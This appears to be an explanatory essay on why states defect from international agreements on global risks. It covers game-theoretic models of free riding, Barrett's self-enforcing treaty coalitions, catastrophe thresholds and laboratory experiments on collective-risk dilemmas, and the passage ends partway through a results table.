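# Why states defect from collective action on global risks, and what this means for coordination

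## What does it mean for a state to defect?

In international politics, a state defects when its government serves its own interest in a way that weakens a joint effort. The effort may be a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, a ban on a class of weapons, economic sanctions or a limit on developing advanced AI. The word comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It has a broader meaning there than in ordinary English, where defecting usually means joining an enemy.

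The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". Climate change, nuclear war and a severe pandemic all fit this definition. Protection from such a risk is often a global public good, which means that no country can be excluded from the benefit and one country's benefit doesn't reduce what is available to others. For example, the ozone layer shields every country from ultraviolet light, including those that did nothing to save it.

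A free rider is a state that benefits from others' effort without contributing its share. The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, blames free riding for the failure to agree on deep emission cuts. Most of the damage from any one country's emissions falls on other countries, and most of the damage a country suffers comes from emissions abroad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the reasoning of would-be free riders. If others produce the good, they will have it without paying, and if others do not, their own contribution will not produce it, so either way they do better to keep their money. This reasoning holds when contributors would lose more by contributing than they would get back, and when their choice has little influence on what others do.

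Inside a country, the government can get round this by taxing everybody, but no authority can tax states in the same way. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, which governs other treaties, obliges the parties to an agreement to perform it in good faith. Under its Article 34 (United Nations *Treaty Series*, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that no state has to join a treaty and no police force can make a member keep its word. A member can also give notice and leave, and its obligations then lapse.

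An agreement among states therefore has to be self-enforcing. According to a study of environmental treaties from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, this means that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In the simplest models, only agreements among two or three states meet this condition.

### The forms defection takes

A government can fail a joint effort in at least seven ways.

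- It refuses to join. The United States signed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, and never ratified it.
- It joins with an empty pledge. Russia promised under Kyoto to hold its emissions to their 1990 level, after economic collapse had already taken them far below it.
- It cheats in secret. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while it ran a hidden weapons programme in the 1980s.
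- It breaches openly. In July 2019 Iran announced that it would enrich uranium beyond the limit in its 2015 nuclear deal, a year after the United States had abandoned the deal.
- It withdraws. Canada left the UN Convention to Combat Desertification in 2013, one of several such exits that year, according to *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance*.
- It blocks a deal for everyone. Pakistan has for years kept the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, from negotiating an end to the production of nuclear weapons material.
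- It trades with a sanctioned country. India bought far more Russian oil after Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022.

Only secret cheating and open violation break an agreement that the state still belongs to. The other kinds of defection are usually lawful, so a count of broken treaties will miss most defection. Barrett calls the record of compliance with treaties exemplary but questions its value. Governments may comply because they fear for their reputation. But they may also sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway, or weaken the obligations until nobody has a reason to cheat. Even a treaty that every country has joined can suffer from free riding, with each country doing too little. Keohane (2016) saw much the same pattern in climate diplomacy up to the Paris Agreement, with a great deal of "climate talk" and little "climate action".

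A state can defect by staying out of a treaty or by joining and then cheating. Barrett argues that if a treaty can deter the first, it can largely deter the second. The worst thing a member can plausibly do is behave as if it had never joined. If the other members can credibly threaten a penalty large enough to prevent that, they can prevent smaller breaches with smaller penalties. His example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, whose parties threatened non-members with trade restrictions. When Russia, a member, threatened not to comply, the others signalled that they would restrict its trade too, and the threat worked.

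### Two games

The standard model of why states defect is the prisoners' dilemma. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* illustrates it with two countries, called China and the United States. Each either restricts its emissions or continues business as usual. Each government ranks the four possible outcomes, scored here from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). China's score comes first in each cell.

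| | United States restricts | United States carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **China restricts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **China carries on** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the United States restricts, China gets 3 by restricting and 4 by carrying on. If the United States carries on, China gets 1 by restricting and 2 by carrying on. China does better by carrying on in either case, so game theorists call carrying on its dominant strategy. The United States faces the same payoffs. Both therefore carry on and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restricted. Neither government has miscalculated or wished the other harm. Exchanging promises would not help, because a government that completely trusts the other's promise still prefers 4 to 3.

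The FAO study considers a penalty of 2 for any country that fails to cut. If we treat the ranks in the table as amounts and subtract 2 from every payoff for carrying on, China gets 3 from restricting and 2 from carrying on, or 1 and 0, depending on what the other country does. Restricting is better in both cases. Firms and individuals can write such a penalty into a contract and have a court collect it. An injured state can take its case to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or to bear the punishment.

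The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, differs only in that each government ranks joint restraint first, above free riding.

| | United States restricts | United States carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **China restricts** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **China carries on** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the United States restricts, China gets 4 by also restricting and only 3 by carrying on. If the United States carries on, China still gets its worst result by restricting. Each government therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. The outcome is stable if both restrict or if neither does, and a history of inaction can keep them in the worse outcome, where neither restricts.

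If these payoffs are treated as amounts, restraint is the better choice for China once it thinks the chance of American restraint is above one half. If restricting alone were much worse, with a payoff of −10 instead of 1, that chance would have to exceed 12 in 13, or about 92 per cent. A government could therefore want to cooperate, believe that the other side probably wanted to as well, and still not cooperate. In this game, good evidence that the other side will cooperate is enough to produce cooperation, whereas in the prisoners' dilemma evidence about the other side's behaviour helps only if a penalty or reward depends on it.

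Scholars disagree about whether climate change is a prisoners' dilemma. Nordhaus, in *The Climate Club* (2020), holds that it is, and that governments failed to see this and so negotiated voluntary agreements that were sure to fail. Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, think that view is out of date. Policies that promote solar and wind power in one place have lowered their price everywhere, and phasing out fossil fuels would slow warming within two decades. They argue that it is therefore no longer true that cutting emissions goes against each party's interest whatever the others do. Their argument is persuasive where clean energy is already the cheapest option, but less so for cuts that still cost a country more than it gains from them.

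If every government knew exactly how much warming would trigger a catastrophe, each would have reason to do its part as long as the others did theirs. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) finds that uncertainty about the threshold makes such cooperation hard to achieve, and that early warning signals can restore it only when they narrow the uncertainty to a very small range.

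Treaty design can also change states' incentives. Barrett observes that when members restrict trade with non-members, joining resembles an assurance game, in which each state prefers to join once enough others have. Supplying the public good itself remains a prisoners' dilemma.

Real negotiations involve far more than two states, which meet repeatedly and can cut emissions by any amount. Because they meet repeatedly, a state can respond to a defection later, and in theory this lets patient states sustain full cooperation. Barrett doubts that this result applies to treaties, because it assumes that the parties never renegotiate, and in practice they often do. Punishing a defector usually hurts the punishers too, so they have a reason to renegotiate instead of punishing in full. With three or more states, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that secures full cooperation.

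### Three governments that look alike

A government that stays out of a climate treaty and keeps burning coal may have any of three motives, and observers cannot tell which from its emissions figures.

A defecting state may be a free rider, which wants the effort to succeed but wants others to do the work. It has the preferences shown in the first table and is pleased when other countries cut their emissions. But a state can free ride only if someone else contributes. When both countries keep emitting as before, both have defected but neither is free riding, because nobody is producing the good.

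An obstructing state, by contrast, would lose if the joint effort succeeded, so it works to stop it. For example, an oil exporter whose budget depends on the fuel that a treaty would phase out would rather every country kept using that fuel than every country restricted it. The shared gain that defines the prisoners' dilemma does not exist for this state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term "collective action problem" for cases in which every member of the group does better if all act than if none do. A group that includes an obstructing state therefore has a conflict of interest rather than a collective action problem in this sense. Cuts by other countries would hurt the exporter, which gives it a reason to attend the negotiations and weaken them.

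Or the government may not believe in the risk. It then sees no benefit in contributing and thinks other countries are wasting their money. Nordhaus lists leaders who "refuse to take the problem seriously" among the obstacles to climate agreements, separately from the incentive to free ride. Such a government may be wrong about its country's interest, in which case the country would gain from a joint effort that its government sees no reason to support.

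A state's reason for defecting affects what might change its conduct. A free rider may cooperate if others make their own cuts conditional on its cuts, or penalise it for staying out. An obstructing state will hold out unless the penalty exceeds what it would lose if the collective effort succeeded, or unless someone compensates it. Evidence might move a government that doubts the risk, but a tariff might also change its conduct, because the tariff costs it as much as it would any other state.

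Barrett also argues that sanctions are fair against free riders but harder to defend against countries that damage the environment and have no interest in protecting it, because sanctions would force them to pay for a benefit they do not want. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by covering developing countries' compliance costs as well as threatening trade restrictions.

Governments also have reasons to misrepresent their motives. An exporting state that fears losing revenue can claim to doubt the science, and a free rider can claim to be too poor to contribute.

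### Does the word presume a duty?

Calling a state a defector sounds like an accusation, but a government that never joined an agreement can fairly object that it has done nothing wrong. The law of treaties largely supports this objection, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent.

Philosophers have argued over the moral version of this complaint for decades, mostly about citizens and their own state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the debate to H.L.A. Hart, who held that people who restrict their liberty in a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Robert Nozick replied that nobody can create a debt by forcing a benefit on someone, and gave the example of a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. John Rawls's principle of fairness avoids this objection because it applies only to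 people who have accepted the benefit voluntarily.

Hart's defenders answer with the example of a village threatened by tigers, where one villager refuses to help build a fence. The refusal does look unfair, because each villager gains more from the fence than they contribute, the burden is shared fairly, and the fence can't protect the others without also protecting the villager who refuses. A stable climate is similar in that no country can be excluded from its benefits. But governments dispute whether the burden is shared fairly and whether every country gains more than it gives up, and an obstructing state does not gain more than it gives up.

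The legal defence has grown weaker on climate. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that duties to prevent climate change arise from customary international law as well as from treaties, and so apply to every state, according to UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN summary. IISD, a research institute, calls this a key point given the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The opinion is not itself binding, but Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) notes that the legal principles it clarifies are. The opinion also affirms a duty to cooperate in good faith, though this is much looser than a duty to join a given treaty or meet a given target.

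We use "defect" in its game theory sense, so a state can defect from an effort it never promised to join. In this sense, India defected from the sanctions on Russia by buying Russian oil, even though it had never agreed to them. Calling this defection does not imply that India wronged anyone.

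## When does a government do better outside an agreement than inside it?

In the two-country prisoners' dilemma, neither government cuts its emissions. With more countries, some may find it worth cooperating even though others stay out. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) set out the model that most later work on this question starts from.

In the model, identical countries share a resource such as the atmosphere. Each country chooses how much pollution to cut. Every country benefits equally from each unit cut, wherever the cut takes place. But a country bears the whole cost of its own cuts, and each further unit costs it more than the last.

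Each government first decides whether to join. The members then choose their cuts together to maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider chooses the cut that is best for itself. The agreement is stable, or self-enforcing, if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, assuming that no other country joins or leaves. Economists borrowed these two tests from research on price-fixing cartels.

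### Ten countries

In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for FAO, Barrett (1995) works through a case with ten countries. In simplified units, each unit abated gives every country a benefit of 1, and abating q units costs a country q²/2. A country that abates q units therefore has a payoff of Q − q²/2, where Q is the total abated by all ten.

A country acting alone abates until any further abatement would cost it more than it gains, which happens at 1 unit. If all ten do this, total abatement is 10 and each country gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If they act together, each unit is worth 10 to the group, so each country abates 10 units. Total abatement is then 100 and each country gets 100 − 50 = 50.

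Suppose one country leaves. The other nine count only the benefits to themselves as a group, so they abate 9 units each, and the leaver goes back to abating 1. Total abatement falls to 82. The leaver's payoff is 82 − 0.5 = 81.5, far more than the 50 it had as a member. The same arithmetic gives the payoffs for coalitions of other sizes.

| Members | Abatement by each member | Total abatement | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
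|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A country gets 14 as a member of a coalition of four but 15.5 as an outsider to a coalition of three, so members of a coalition of four leave and no outsider joins a coalition of three. A member of a coalition of three gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, and Barrett assumes that an indifferent country joins. The stable agreement therefore has three members, and total abatement is 16, compared with 100 under full cooperation. The ten countries together get 143, compared with 95 without an agreement and 500 under full cooperation.

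Outsiders do better than members whatever the size of the coalition. Every country would like the three-member treaty to exist but would prefer that three other countries join it. Barrett concedes that it isn't obvious how identical countries would sort themselves into members and outsiders.

### Why the limit is three

Take a coalition of k members, each abating k units. If one leaves, its own abatement falls from k to 1, a drop of k − 1. Each of the k − 1 remaining members abates one unit less, which is another drop of k − 1. The leaver therefore loses benefits worth 2(k − 1). It saves k²/2 − 1/2 in costs, which is the same as (k − 1)(k + 1)/2. It stays only if

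2(k − 1) ≥ (k − 1)(k + 1)/2.

Dividing both sides by k − 1 and multiplying by 2 gives 4 ≥ k + 1, so k can be at most 3.

This condition doesn't depend on the number of countries in the world, because the other outsiders abate 1 unit each whatever the members do. The sizes of the benefit and the cost don't matter either. As Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation*, changing them alters the gain and the loss from leaving in the same proportion. With 200 countries, a coalition of three would raise total abatement from 200 units to 206, while full cooperation would raise it to 40,000.

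The exact limit depends on the shape of the benefits and costs. When Barrett assumed that each further unit of total abatement brings a smaller benefit, he found that an agreement could have anywhere from no members to all countries, depending on the parameter values. Rubio and Ulph, in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, describe a similar range, from two countries to all of them, for Barrett's 1994 version, in which members move first and outsiders respond. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, in *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2006), solved a version of that model in which countries choose emissions. They found a single stable agreement with two, three or four members, and at that size the members' welfare is almost as low as it can be.

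### Large treaties that gain little

Barrett concludes more generally that a large coalition is stable mainly when it achieves little beyond what its members would have done anyway. A simpler model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows why. Each country either cooperates or does not. In the simplest case, cooperating costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of d.

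Suppose there are 150 countries, c is 4 and d is 3. If all of them cooperate, each gets 450 − 4 = 446. If one leaves, the other 149 still get 443 each, so they keep cooperating. The country that left saves 4 and loses only 3. The same is true for every other member, so countries keep leaving until two are left. Those two stay, because if either left, the other would be giving up 4 to gain 3 and would stop cooperating too.

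Now suppose c is 149 and d is 1. If all 150 countries cooperate, each gets 150 − 149 = 1. If one leaves, the other 149 get nothing from continuing, so they might as well stop, and the country that left loses its 1. All 150 countries therefore stay in the treaty, and each gains 1.

A country stays in an agreement because it expects the others to stop cooperating if it leaves. They will stop only if cooperation was barely worthwhile for them to begin with. When cooperation is very valuable, the country knows that the remaining members will continue without it.

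The "gain" in this argument is the improvement over what countries would do on their own, so a treaty on a very serious problem can still count as a small gain. Barrett puts the Montreal Protocol in this category. The benefits of banning ozone-depleting chemicals were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country followed. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members. Similarly, *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) reports that much cheaper abatement technology allows large stable coalitions, because members and free riders then behave almost alike. A large membership is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has changed what governments do.

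### Repeated play

So far countries have chosen only once, but if they choose again every year, members can threaten to stop cooperating when anybody cheats. Suppose the ten countries agree to abate 10 units each, and to return permanently to 1 unit each if any of them cheats. A country that cheats while the other nine are still abating 10 units gets 90.5 that year, 40.5 more than if it had complied. In every later year it gets 9.5, 40.5 less than if it had complied. A government therefore gains nothing by cheating if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. According to the FAO report, this threshold is the same for any number of countries.

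But the threat is hard to carry out. Once a country has cheated, the punishment leaves all ten with 9.5 a year when they could have 50 each by forgiving the cheater and starting again. A government thinking of cheating can foresee this.

In Barrett's 1998 theory, a threat is therefore credible only if the countries that have to carry it out would not, as a group, prefer to forgive. He considers a milder punishment called Getting-Even, in which the cheater must cooperate again while the others withhold cooperation for as many rounds as it cheated. Suppose each country that cooperates gives up 4 and provides 3 to every country, including itself. With two countries, the punisher gets 3 per round from the other's cooperation and gives up nothing. Forgiving would give it 6 − 4 = 2, so it punishes. With three countries, each of the two punishers still gets 3, but forgiving would give each of them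 9 − 4 = 5, so they forgive and the threat is not credible.

Full cooperation in this model can survive only if there are no more than 1 + c/d countries. The limit is two countries in the first example and 150 in the second, the same as when the game is played once. Barrett also found that having only some of the countries do the punishing does not help.

At the time, Abram and Antonia Chayes held that states keep their treaties because of international norms, while George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states keep them because the treaties require little of them. Barrett assumed, for the sake of argument, that every state keeps every treaty it joins. Even then, with five countries, a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3, two countries join and three stay out. Perfect compliance adds no members, which supports Barrett's view that deterring free riders is harder than enforcing compliance.

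Harstad thinks compliance is arguably harder to secure than participation. A country that openly stays out of the ten-country agreement gets 81.5, because the other nine reduce their own cuts in response. A member that cheats gets 90.5 until the others notice. Whether Harstad or Barrett is right depends on how quickly they notice. Barrett assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does and that governments care almost as much about later years as about this one, so a single year of extra gain hardly matters. That is reasonable for a large power plant, but Harstad's view is the better guide if a breach could stay hidden for years or pay off before anyone responded.

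### If others might leave too

Barrett's small coalitions follow from what a government expects to happen after it leaves. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, call the result "entirely driven" by the two stability tests, which assume that a country that leaves expects everyone else to stay. If a member of the ten-country agreement instead expected the whole deal to collapse, it would stay, because it gets 50 inside the agreement and would get 9.5 after a collapse. In Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens's theory, which is built on that expectation, all countries can cooperate. Barrett objects that the threat isn't credible. The nine remaining countries would get 41.5 each by keeping the agreement and 9.5 by abandoning it.

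A far-sighted government would expect something in between. Suppose countries can leave but not return, and each works out who would follow it. A coalition of four is unstable, as before, and shrinks to three. If a member leaves a coalition of five, another will follow, and the first will then be outside a coalition of three and get 15.5. It gets 17.5 by staying, so five is stable. By the same reasoning, six and seven are unstable and eight is stable, because a member of eight gets 34 and would end up with 29.5 if it left. Eight countries abating 8 units each bring total abatement to 66, about four times what the coalition of three achieves. Agreements of nine or ten countries still shrink to eight.

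Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, in *Climate Coalitions with Sophisticated Policy Makers*, gave governments this kind of foresight in a model of the economy and the climate. They found that much larger coalitions could last, alongside smaller ones. Even without foresight, the world could have more than one coalition. In the ten-country case, three groups of three would bring total abatement to 28. The results for far-sighted governments depend on each government believing that its exit would prompt others to leave. A government that expects the rest to stay will leave any coalition of more than three.

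Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, assumes that countries can build larger agreements on top of smaller ones and make unlimited payments to each other. He proves that once a global agreement exists, nobody dissolves it, however much governments care about the future. But in his model a member can leave only by cancelling the whole agreement, so it can't benefit from the others' continued emissions cuts. Actual treaties usually outlive a departure, as the Kyoto Protocol did when Canada withdrew. Heitzig also proves that countries will reach a global agreement in the first place if there are only three of them, if they care little about the future, or if the stakes in dividing the benefits are small enough compared with the joint gain. In other cases he has not ruled out that blocs might form and dissolve without end.

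### Unequal countries

Real countries differ a great deal, but Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, found that coalitions did not grow when countries suffered different amounts of harm from the same pollution, although those with most to lose might be expected to form a larger one. With two types of country, an agreement that includes both is stable only if the types hardly differ, and then it has one member of each. Making countries unequal could even break up an agreement that identical countries would have kept.

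Payments between members can change this. The same paper cites work by Fuentes-Albero and Rubio, who found that inequality makes little difference on its own but increases cooperation once countries can pay each other. This is probably because a country that suffers badly can afford to compensate one that doesn't. Pavlova and de Zeeuw found large coalitions without payments when countries differed enough in both their benefits from emitting and the damage they suffered. But these coalitions depended on members that suffer little from pollution and so contribute little, and the gains were very small.

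### Long contracts

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models an agreement whose members decide how long it will last. The agreement limits emissions but lets each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. A country that has already invested can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit at the next negotiation. Governments foresee this and invest little when a negotiation is near.

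This is a drawback of short agreements, but it can help to keep countries in. If every expected member joins, they sign a long agreement and invest. If one stays out, the others may sign a short agreement, hoping the absent country will join the next one, and invest little in the meantime. That country then benefits less from their efforts than it would have under a long agreement.

The number of countries this can hold together depends heavily on the values assumed. Suppose governments value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one, and the cost of adding clean energy rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy. Harstad's formulas then allow a coalition of up to 21 countries. If the cost of adding clean energy rises twice as steeply, the maximum falls to four.

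The order of events matters too. When Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) changed it so that short agreements no longer discouraged investment, the coalition was small again. The model also assumes that members keep to their emission limits for as long as the agreement lasts. Actual treaties often let members withdraw after giving notice, which weakens the case for relying on long contracts alone.

### Modest and varied commitments

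A treaty can also attract more members by requiring less of them. Harstad considers members that count each other's benefits for less than their own. If we apply his formula to the ten-country case, all ten are willing to stay when each has to abate 3 units instead of 10, provided the others would abate slightly less if one left. Total abatement is 30, and each country gets 25.5, which is more than even the outsiders get when three countries sign an ambitious treaty.

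However, this arrangement can sustain at most 3 units of abatement per country, regardless of the number of countries. With 200 countries, total abatement would be 600, compared with 40,000 under full cooperation. The arrangement also depends on members not raising their cuts once all ten have joined. They would gain as a group by doing so, but each would then have a reason to leave. Harstad sees the Paris Agreement as broad but shallow in this sense, with almost every country taking part and each setting its own pledge.

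A single commitment for everyone is also wasteful when some countries can cut emissions much more cheaply than others. *Designing the Optimal International Climate Agreement with Variability in Commitments* (2021) considers an organisation that sets a separate limit for each country. Each government knows its own costs better than anyone else and has a reason to exaggerate them so that others will do more. If the organisation has to rely on what governments report, the best agreement it can achieve gives every country the same limit, even when it can impose heavy penalties.

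If the organisation can investigate the reports, it can set different limits and may even reach the best possible outcome for the world. This requires that a government lose something by staying outside, such as the benefits of a club or an alliance. The more a government would lose, the less the organisation needs to investigate.

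## How does the type of risk change the incentive to cooperate?

Countries' efforts against many global risks are not interchangeable, though the models of coalition size treat a unit of abatement in Brazil as equal to one in Japan. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, however high the others are. He argued that people's incentive to contribute depends on how their efforts combine. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the idea to global risks.

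### Four ways in which efforts combine

With emission cuts, the outcome depends on the sum of all countries' efforts. China, the United States and India together emit about half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, so defection by two or three countries that large can put a climate target out of reach. The hundred smallest emitters could all defect with little effect.

Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest effort. While a virus still circulates in one country, travellers can carry it abroad, so every other country has to keep vaccinating. One defector is enough to deny the whole world the main benefit, and it doesn't have to be a national government. In 2003 the authorities in Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, suspended polio vaccination for almost a year because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. The virus then reinfected about 20 countries that had been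 free of it.

Governments have less reason to defect from eradicating a disease than from cutting emissions. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one can stop vaccinating if it eliminates it too. This makes eradication an assurance game rather than a prisoners' dilemma. A holdout is more likely to be poor, at war or suspicious of the campaign than to be free riding, so helping it usually makes more sense than punishing it. Foreign donors paid about a third of the roughly $300 million cost of the final campaign that eradicated smallpox. But such funding depends on the total that donors give, so rich countries can free ride on one another's donations.

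Deflecting an asteroid takes only one successful mission. In 2022 NASA, the US space agency, crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Most countries contributed nothing, and this did no harm. Defection would be disastrous only if every state capable of such a mission held back, and one that expected to be hit would pay for the mission alone if necessary. Cooperation is harder when the asteroid threatens somebody else, since each capable state may wait for another to act. A partly successful mission could also move the point of impact from one country to another.

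Solar geoengineering is meant to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, and the danger is that one state does too much of it. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner, in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment* (2018), put the cost at about $2.25 billion a year, which many governments could afford. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman called a state that can impose such an action on everyone a "free driver". Suppose three countries want 0.2, 0.5 and 1 degree of cooling, and the cost is too small to matter. The third country adds particles until it gets its full degree, and the other two get more cooling than they want, along with any change in rainfall.

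A single state can also defeat cooperation on solar geoengineering, but unlike the holdout in an eradication campaign, it gains by defecting. Weitzman proposed requiring a large majority of countries to approve any deployment, but it would be hard to get a state that can act alone to accept the result of the vote. However, the particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so a state that deployed them alone would have to keep replacing them despite any pressure from other states. Advanced AI would resemble this case if one developer's system could endanger every country.

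### Known and unknown thresholds

The damage from climate change may not rise steadily with total emissions. If an ice sheet would collapse once warming passed a certain point, the last few tonnes of emissions before that point would matter far more than the rest. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) analyses when the prospect of such a collapse would make governments cooperate.

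He started from the earlier model, in which each unit of abatement gives every country a benefit of 1 and abating q units costs a country q²/2. He then added a catastrophe that costs every country X if total abatement falls short of a threshold. In his example, 20 countries have to abate 600 units in total, or 30 each. A country that does its share gets 600 − 30²/2 = 150. If it abates only 1 unit, the total falls to 571 and it gets 571 − 1²/2 − X = 570.5 − X. It therefore does its share if X is at least 420.5.

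Above that figure, the prisoners' dilemma becomes a coordination problem. Each country wants to abate 30 units if the others do. Everyone doing almost nothing is also stable, because no country would gain by reaching the threshold alone. A treaty can settle which of the two outcomes governments aim for, and Barrett argues that the threat of catastrophe then enforces the agreement to avoid it.

If X is between 50 and 420.5, the countries would gain as a group from avoiding the catastrophe, but each does better by defecting. No treaty can prevent the catastrophe in this example. Below 50, avoiding it costs more than it is worth.

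Countries find it harder to coordinate to prevent a climate catastrophe because cutting emissions also slows gradual warming. If cuts did nothing except prevent the catastrophe, countries could coordinate to avoid any catastrophe worth avoiding. But a defector still benefits from the slower warming that other countries' cuts bring, even after the world crosses the catastrophe threshold.

The treaty deters withdrawal by a kind of brinkmanship. If X is 500 and one country leaves, the other 19 abate slightly less than before. The leaver then has to abate 32.6 units instead of 30 to prevent the catastrophe, so it would have done better to stay. This works only if the members can commit to doing no more and the leaver believes them.

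It also works only if everyone knows where the threshold is. Suppose X is 1,000, more than twice what the treaty needs when the threshold is known to be 600, but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 700. Within that range, each unit of abatement lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200. That is worth 5 to each country, on top of the ordinary benefit of 1, so no country will voluntarily abate more than 6 units. But if all 20 countries abate 6 units, the total is only 120. An extra unit doesn't reduce the risk at that level, so each country goes back to 1 unit.

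The countries would do best as a group by abating 700 units, which would eliminate the risk of catastrophe. Acting separately, they abate 20 units, the same amount as they would if there were no such risk.

In Barrett's model, uncertainty about the size of the loss does not weaken the incentive to cooperate, because governments care only about the average loss. An even chance of losing 500 or 1,500 has the same effect as a certain loss of 1,000.

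Countries may still cooperate fully if the threshold is only slightly uncertain. If it lay between 590 and 610, each unit of abatement would lower the risk by 1 in 20, and a loss of 590 would be enough to keep every country at full abatement. Barrett's published table gives a much higher figure, 8,703, which is hard to reconcile with his payoff formula. With either figure, climate science can't locate thresholds nearly precisely enough. Barrett cites an estimate that the polar ice sheets have a critical threshold somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. He jokingly suggests building a doomsday machine that would set off a catastrophe at a specified concentration.

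### Tests in the laboratory

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, they all kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they faced a 90 per cent chance of losing it. Each student would keep €20 if everyone paid €2 a round, but only €4 on average if nobody paid. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target. With a 50 per cent chance of loss, one group in ten reached it, and with a 10 per cent chance, none did.

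Barrett attributes the failures at 90 per cent mainly to the ban on communication, which real negotiators don't face. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, therefore let players announce a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge for themselves. They recruited 40 groups of ten students in Magdeburg, Germany. Each player had €11 to spend and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost money from a separate fund of €20.

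Ten groups knew that they needed 150 chips and would each lose €15 if they fell short. Another ten knew the threshold, but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. For the other 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and half of these did not know the exact loss either.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, including all ten that were unsure how large the loss would be, but none of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold did. Groups that knew the threshold bought just over 150 chips on average, compared with fewer than 80 for groups that didn't.

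The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold was known and the others each bought 15 chips, a player who bought none saved €6 but lost €15. When the threshold was uncertain, an expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to its buyer: 5 cents directly, and 15 cents because it cut the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point.

When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged. Players who didn't know it proposed higher targets, but about four in five of them contributed less than they had pledged. The theory predicted that nobody would buy any chips when the threshold was uncertain, but about 70 per cent of players bought some, often just the cheap ones.

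Barrett and Dannenberg later tested narrower ranges for the threshold. With these payoffs, cooperation should become possible once the range is narrower than about 16 chips. None of the ten groups succeeded when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but four of ten did when it lay between 145 and 155.

Two newer experiments used the ten-round game again and let players announce targets and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports on 240 people at an Australian university, who played in groups of six and started with $40 each. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online, put them in groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens worth £0.50 apiece. In both experiments, players whose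 group fell short of the threshold lost 90 per cent of what they had left. The table shows how many groups reached the threshold when it was known, and how many reached the middle of its possible range when it was not.

| Experiment | Known threshold | Groups reaching it | Uncertain threshold | Groups reaching the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg, groups of ten | 150 chips | 18 of 20 | 100–200 | 0 of 20 |
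| Australia, groups of six | $120 | 9 of 10 | $0–240 | 3 of 10 |
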